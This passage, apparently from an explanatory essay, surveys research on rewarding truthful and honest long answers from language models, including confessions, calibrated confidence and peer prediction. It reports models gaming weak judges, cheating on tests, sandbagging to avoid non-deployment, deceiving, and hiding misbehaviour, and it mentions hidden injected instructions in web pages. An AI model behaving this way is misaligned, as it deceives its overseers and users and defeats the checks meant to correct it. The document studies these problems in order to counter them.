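None of these rewards detects when a particular fact is missing. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, address this by giving each question a checklist. They sample eight answers from the original model, split them into claims, and keep the important ones that Wikipedia supports. During training, another model marks each checklist item as correct, contradicted or missing in the new answer. Recall is the share of all items that are correct, and precision is the share of mentioned items that are correct.

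Suppose the checklist has ten facts. An answer that gets eight right and two wrong scores 0.8 on both precision and recall. An answer with one correct fact has a precision of 1.0 but a recall of only 0.1. In one test, the researchers gave precision two thirds of the weight and recall one third. The longer answer then scores 0.80 and the shorter one 0.70, which gives the model an incentive to say more.

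Another reward covers claims that aren't on the list. A small model provides it, which the researchers trained on the original model's supported and refuted claims so that the main training needs no web searches. Li, Wang and colleagues report that rewards based on precision consistently lowered recall, while their own rewards balanced the two best.

A checklist can be used to penalize omissions, such as leaving a collision out of a car listing. But this checklist contains only facts that the original model stated in at least one of its eight answers. If a model never mentions a car's problems, the checklist won't include them.

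### Stating confidence sentence by sentence

Instead of dropping a doubtful claim, a model can keep it and say how doubtful it is. *Rewarding Doubt* (2025) trained models to state a calibrated confidence in a single answer. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LoVeC*, extend this to long answers, in which the model puts a number from 0 to 10 after every sentence. They rescale this number to a confidence c between 0 and 1, and a fact-checking model gives the sentence a score f on the same scale. Apart from some constants, the reward is the average over all sentences of

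f log(c) + (1 − f) log(1 − c).

This is the logarithmic score, which is proper, so the model does best by setting c to the value of f it expects. It penalises confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score does. The model can make a false claim without penalty if it gives the claim low confidence. The answer with eight true claims and two false ones, each in its own sentence, can therefore earn the full reward.

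The average still favors obvious sentences. A sentence to which the model assigns a 50% chance of being true has an expected score of −0.69, compared with −0.20 for one at 95%. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues include a reward for informativeness and report that training changed neither the length nor the accuracy of the answers.

LoVeC gave more accurate confidence figures than LUQ, which generates several answers and measures how well they agree. For sentences in a fixed set of biographies, the mean squared error of the confidence figures was 0.085 for LoVeC and 0.200 for LUQ. But LoVeC was barely better at identifying the weaker sentences, with a correlation between confidence and accuracy of 0.65, compared with 0.64 for LUQ. LoVeC was about 20 times as fast. Asking the untrained model for its confidence produced a correlation of 0.01.

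Scoring whole sentences can hide which claim is doubtful. Suppose a model writes "The car has 80,000 miles and has never been in an accident", knowing that the mileage is right but the accident claim is false. If the checker scores the sentence at 0.5, the model does best by reporting 0.5 confidence, the same figure a model with no idea about either claim would give.

### A second report about the first

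A long answer can also fail because the model ignored an instruction or cheated on a test, which a fact-checker may not notice. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to train a model to report such failures. After the model answers, a system message prompts it to write a confession. The model lists the explicit and implicit instructions its answer should have followed, explains whether it followed each one, and notes anything it was unsure about. Each instruction is an attribute that the confession reports on.

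Suppose a website tells an AI to write a listing that mentions every recorded accident and stays under 100 words. The AI writes 80 words but leaves out a recorded collision. In an honest confession, the AI reports that the listing met the word limit but broke the rule about accidents.

OpenAI rewards the two outputs separately. The answer earns the usual reward for qualities such as correctness, style and safety. A judge model scores the confession on whether it lists all the objectives, assesses each one accurately and covers the uncertainties. This score never affects the reward for the answer, so the AI isn't penalized for admitting that it hid the collision. According to the ML Safety Newsletter, the researchers used this procedure 25% of the time while training GPT-5.

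Confessions work like the separate critic that Lovén and colleagues proposed, except that the same model writes the answer and critiques it. This gives the critic access to everything the model processed while answering.

### Why confessing may be easier than lying

The judge doesn't know for certain whether the model broke a rule, so the model might try to fool it. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that telling the truth is usually the easier way to earn the reward. Suppose a model faces a hard programming task. An honest attempt has a 10% chance of passing the tests and a trick has a 50% chance, so the model does best by cheating. When it then has to report whether it cheated, a false denial might also fool the judge 50% of the time. But if the model confesses, it can show exactly how it cheated, and the judge can easily check that. Honesty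 is the better strategy if the judge accepts a true confession more than 50% of the time.

The judge can therefore be easy to fool, as long as it accepts true admissions more often than false denials. OpenAI tested this by training a model with a weak judge for both its answers and its confessions. One task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, and the model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths. During training, the judge became worse at detecting violations in the answers, but the confessions became more accurate. By the end, the model admitted nearly all of its violations.

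Honesty about word counts is relatively easy to reward, because even a weak judge can verify a wrong count once the model points it out. Honesty may be harder to reward when the judge can't see the evidence. If an AI admits hiding a collision whose damage was expertly repaired, a judge who sees only photographs of a car that looks undamaged might reject the admission and accept a denial. Training would then reward the denial, for the same reason that an AI can learn to imitate a mistaken inspector.

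### What the tests of confessions found

OpenAI tested the trained version of GPT-5 on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. From OpenAI's wording, this seems to be a share of all cases, not of violations. If the model broke an instruction in 40% of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess 11% of its violations.

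Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a newer, somewhat improved version of the training. They had another model sort the confessions by how clearly they admitted the bad behaviour. When the model had behaved well, training made little difference, because the untrained model rarely made false confessions. When it had behaved badly, the trained model was much more likely to name the behaviour and say which objective it had failed. The untrained model more often said only that it was unsure whether it had done anything wrong.

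The results appeared to get worse on a test of sandbagging, in which the model reads that it will not be deployed if it scores above 50%. In most of the missed cases, the model admitted submitting wrong answers but did not say it did so to stay below the limit. Barak and colleagues call these cases borderline. They are also omissions, like the missing collision in the car listing.

According to OpenAI, almost all of the missed violations happened because the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. The ML Safety Newsletter attributes all of them to these causes. In either case, confessions test honesty rather than truthfulness. An AI that unknowingly copied a false mileage would honestly report that it had followed the instruction to be accurate.

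The fixed format also limits what a confession reveals. Barak and colleagues point out that a model might answer every question honestly without mentioning a problem nobody asked about. The model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, can reveal such problems. In the team's preliminary comparison, a monitor given confessions often did worse than one given the chain of thought, though confessions helped in some cases. Many of these tests asked whether a hint or bias had influenced the answer, whereas confessions are mainly for reporting violations. Confessions also work when the model writes no chain of thought.

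The ML Safety Newsletter warns that using confessions to train away bad behaviour could favour both models that behave well and models that hide their misbehaviour. In the car example, if the AI earned rewards for sales and the website rejected every listing that came with an admission, the AI would again have a reason to deny hiding the collision.

### Comparing sources with each other

All these methods rely on a judge or fact-checker to assess the claims. When no reliable one exists, a designer can compare several independent reports instead. *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (Jiang, Feng and Mehta, 2025) applies this approach to search engines that combine several web pages into one answer. Web authors want the engine to use their pages, so the designer can reward accurate pages by including them.

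To score a page, a language model drafts a summary of other pages and splits it into claims. It then records whether each page supports, contradicts or does not address each claim. Because the claims come only from other pages, the scored page's author can't choose convenient ones. For each pair of pages, the score is how often they agree about the same claim minus how often one page's stance on a claim matches the other's stance on an unrelated claim. The subtraction removes agreement that gives no information about the facts, such as agreement between two pages that support every claim.

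Suppose half the claims are true, and two pages each judge 90% of them correctly, with independent errors. They agree on the same claim 82% of the time and on unrelated claims 50% of the time, so each page scores the difference, 0.32. If one author reverses a quarter of their page's stances, its score falls to 0.16. A page that supports every claim scores 0. A page that addresses only half the claims gets half the score.

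Jiang and colleagues prove that, with enough claims, no strategy does better for an author than checking the facts and reporting them truthfully, and writing without checking does strictly worse. They assume that the other pages are informative on average and that errors are independent once the truth is known. In the example, their formula requires more than 500 claims to guarantee that an author who reverses half of a page's stances gains no more than a tenth of the value of being included. They also show that the number of claims doesn't matter if a page's chance of inclusion rises linearly with its score.

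They tested the method on about 2,400 questions. For each one, a language model wrote seven pages: four reliable ones, a correct but very short one, and two with a wrong answer. One of the wrong pages also contained hidden instructions for the summariser. The share of summaries with the right answer was:

| Method | Natural Questions | ClashEval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summary | 25.1% | 15.6% |
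| Summary limited to claims that most pages support | 38.6% | 38.4% |
| Summary of high-scoring pages | 72.3% | 77.1% |

Precision and recall also rose, so the summaries did not become more accurate by leaving information out. The researchers also added four pages that contradicted every claim. A simple majority score ranked these pages highly, while the new method scored them near zero.

### Rewarding answers that help predict other answers

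Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use a related idea, *peer prediction*, to train language models. Several models answer the same question. A small model, the "expert", estimates how likely one model's answer is, then reads another model's answer and estimates again. The model whose answer it read earns

log(probability after reading) − log(probability before reading).

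Nobody needs to know the right answer. The method works if honest answers reflect the same facts and therefore help predict each other.

Suppose two AIs report whether a car has flood damage. The expert puts the chance that either AI reports damage at 30%, or 60% if the other AI has reported it. One AI finds signs of a flood. If it reports damage, it scores 0.69 when the other AI also does and −0.56 when the other AI doesn't, an average of 0.19. If it hides the damage, it averages −0.27, because its report makes the expert think the other AI is less likely to report damage, which the other AI will probably do.

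Qiu and colleagues prove that if all the models and the expert share the same starting beliefs, no model can gain by lying when the others are honest. They also prove that no other equilibrium gives any of them a higher expected payoff. When starting beliefs differ, a second theorem gives an approximate version of the first result for large and varied groups. With four possible answers and moderate disagreement, its formula can require about 1,500 models and as many experts, and open-ended answers would require more.

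The training experiment used four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, one of which had instructions to deceive, and a single expert with 135 million parameters. The researchers fine-tuned a copy on 50,000 deceptive answers, then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. It recovered most of its lost accuracy and did better than when a judge model with 7 billion parameters chose the answers.

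The method often worked better with a weaker expert, though not consistently. Qiu and colleagues compare a weaker expert to a juror who can't work out the answer alone and so relies more on testimony, which means a misleading witness does more damage to the juror's prediction. But when an honest and a deceptive version of Qwen2.5-7B answered the same questions, the honest one scored higher 79% of the time with a 360-million-parameter expert, 44% with a 3-billion-parameter one and 74% with a 7-billion-parameter one.

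The correlation between peer-prediction scores and accuracy also varies by subject. Across topics in mathematics, it was 0.80. It was 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge, where models with higher scores tended to be less accurate. Facts about a used car seem closer to general knowledge than to mathematics.

### When several sources share an error

Both methods can reward a mistake that several sources share. Suppose the other AIs in the flood example learned from listings that never mention floods, so they always miss the damage, but the expert doesn't know this. The AI that reports the damage now always earns −0.56, but it would earn 0.17 by denying it. After enough training, it would learn to deny the damage.

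The same thing can happen with web pages. If several pages copy one article that gets 10% of the claims wrong, they agree with each other completely and each scores 0.50 against the others. A page with no errors scores only 0.40 against them. Jiang and colleagues' main experiments don't test this problem, because the four reliable pages for each question were paraphrases of the same correct answer.

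Qiu and colleagues varied the number of deceptive models in a group of four. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive models scored lower than honest ones when there was only one deceptive model, but higher when there were two or three. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest models still scored higher when there were two deceptive models, and the results were mixed with three. In other tests, the method worked with models from different families and with a model that had become misleading through ordinary training on human feedback.

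Qiu and colleagues suggest choosing the expert by testing candidates on a few questions with known answers. These tests could also reveal some shared errors, but the website would have to include cars with confirmed flood damage to find this one.
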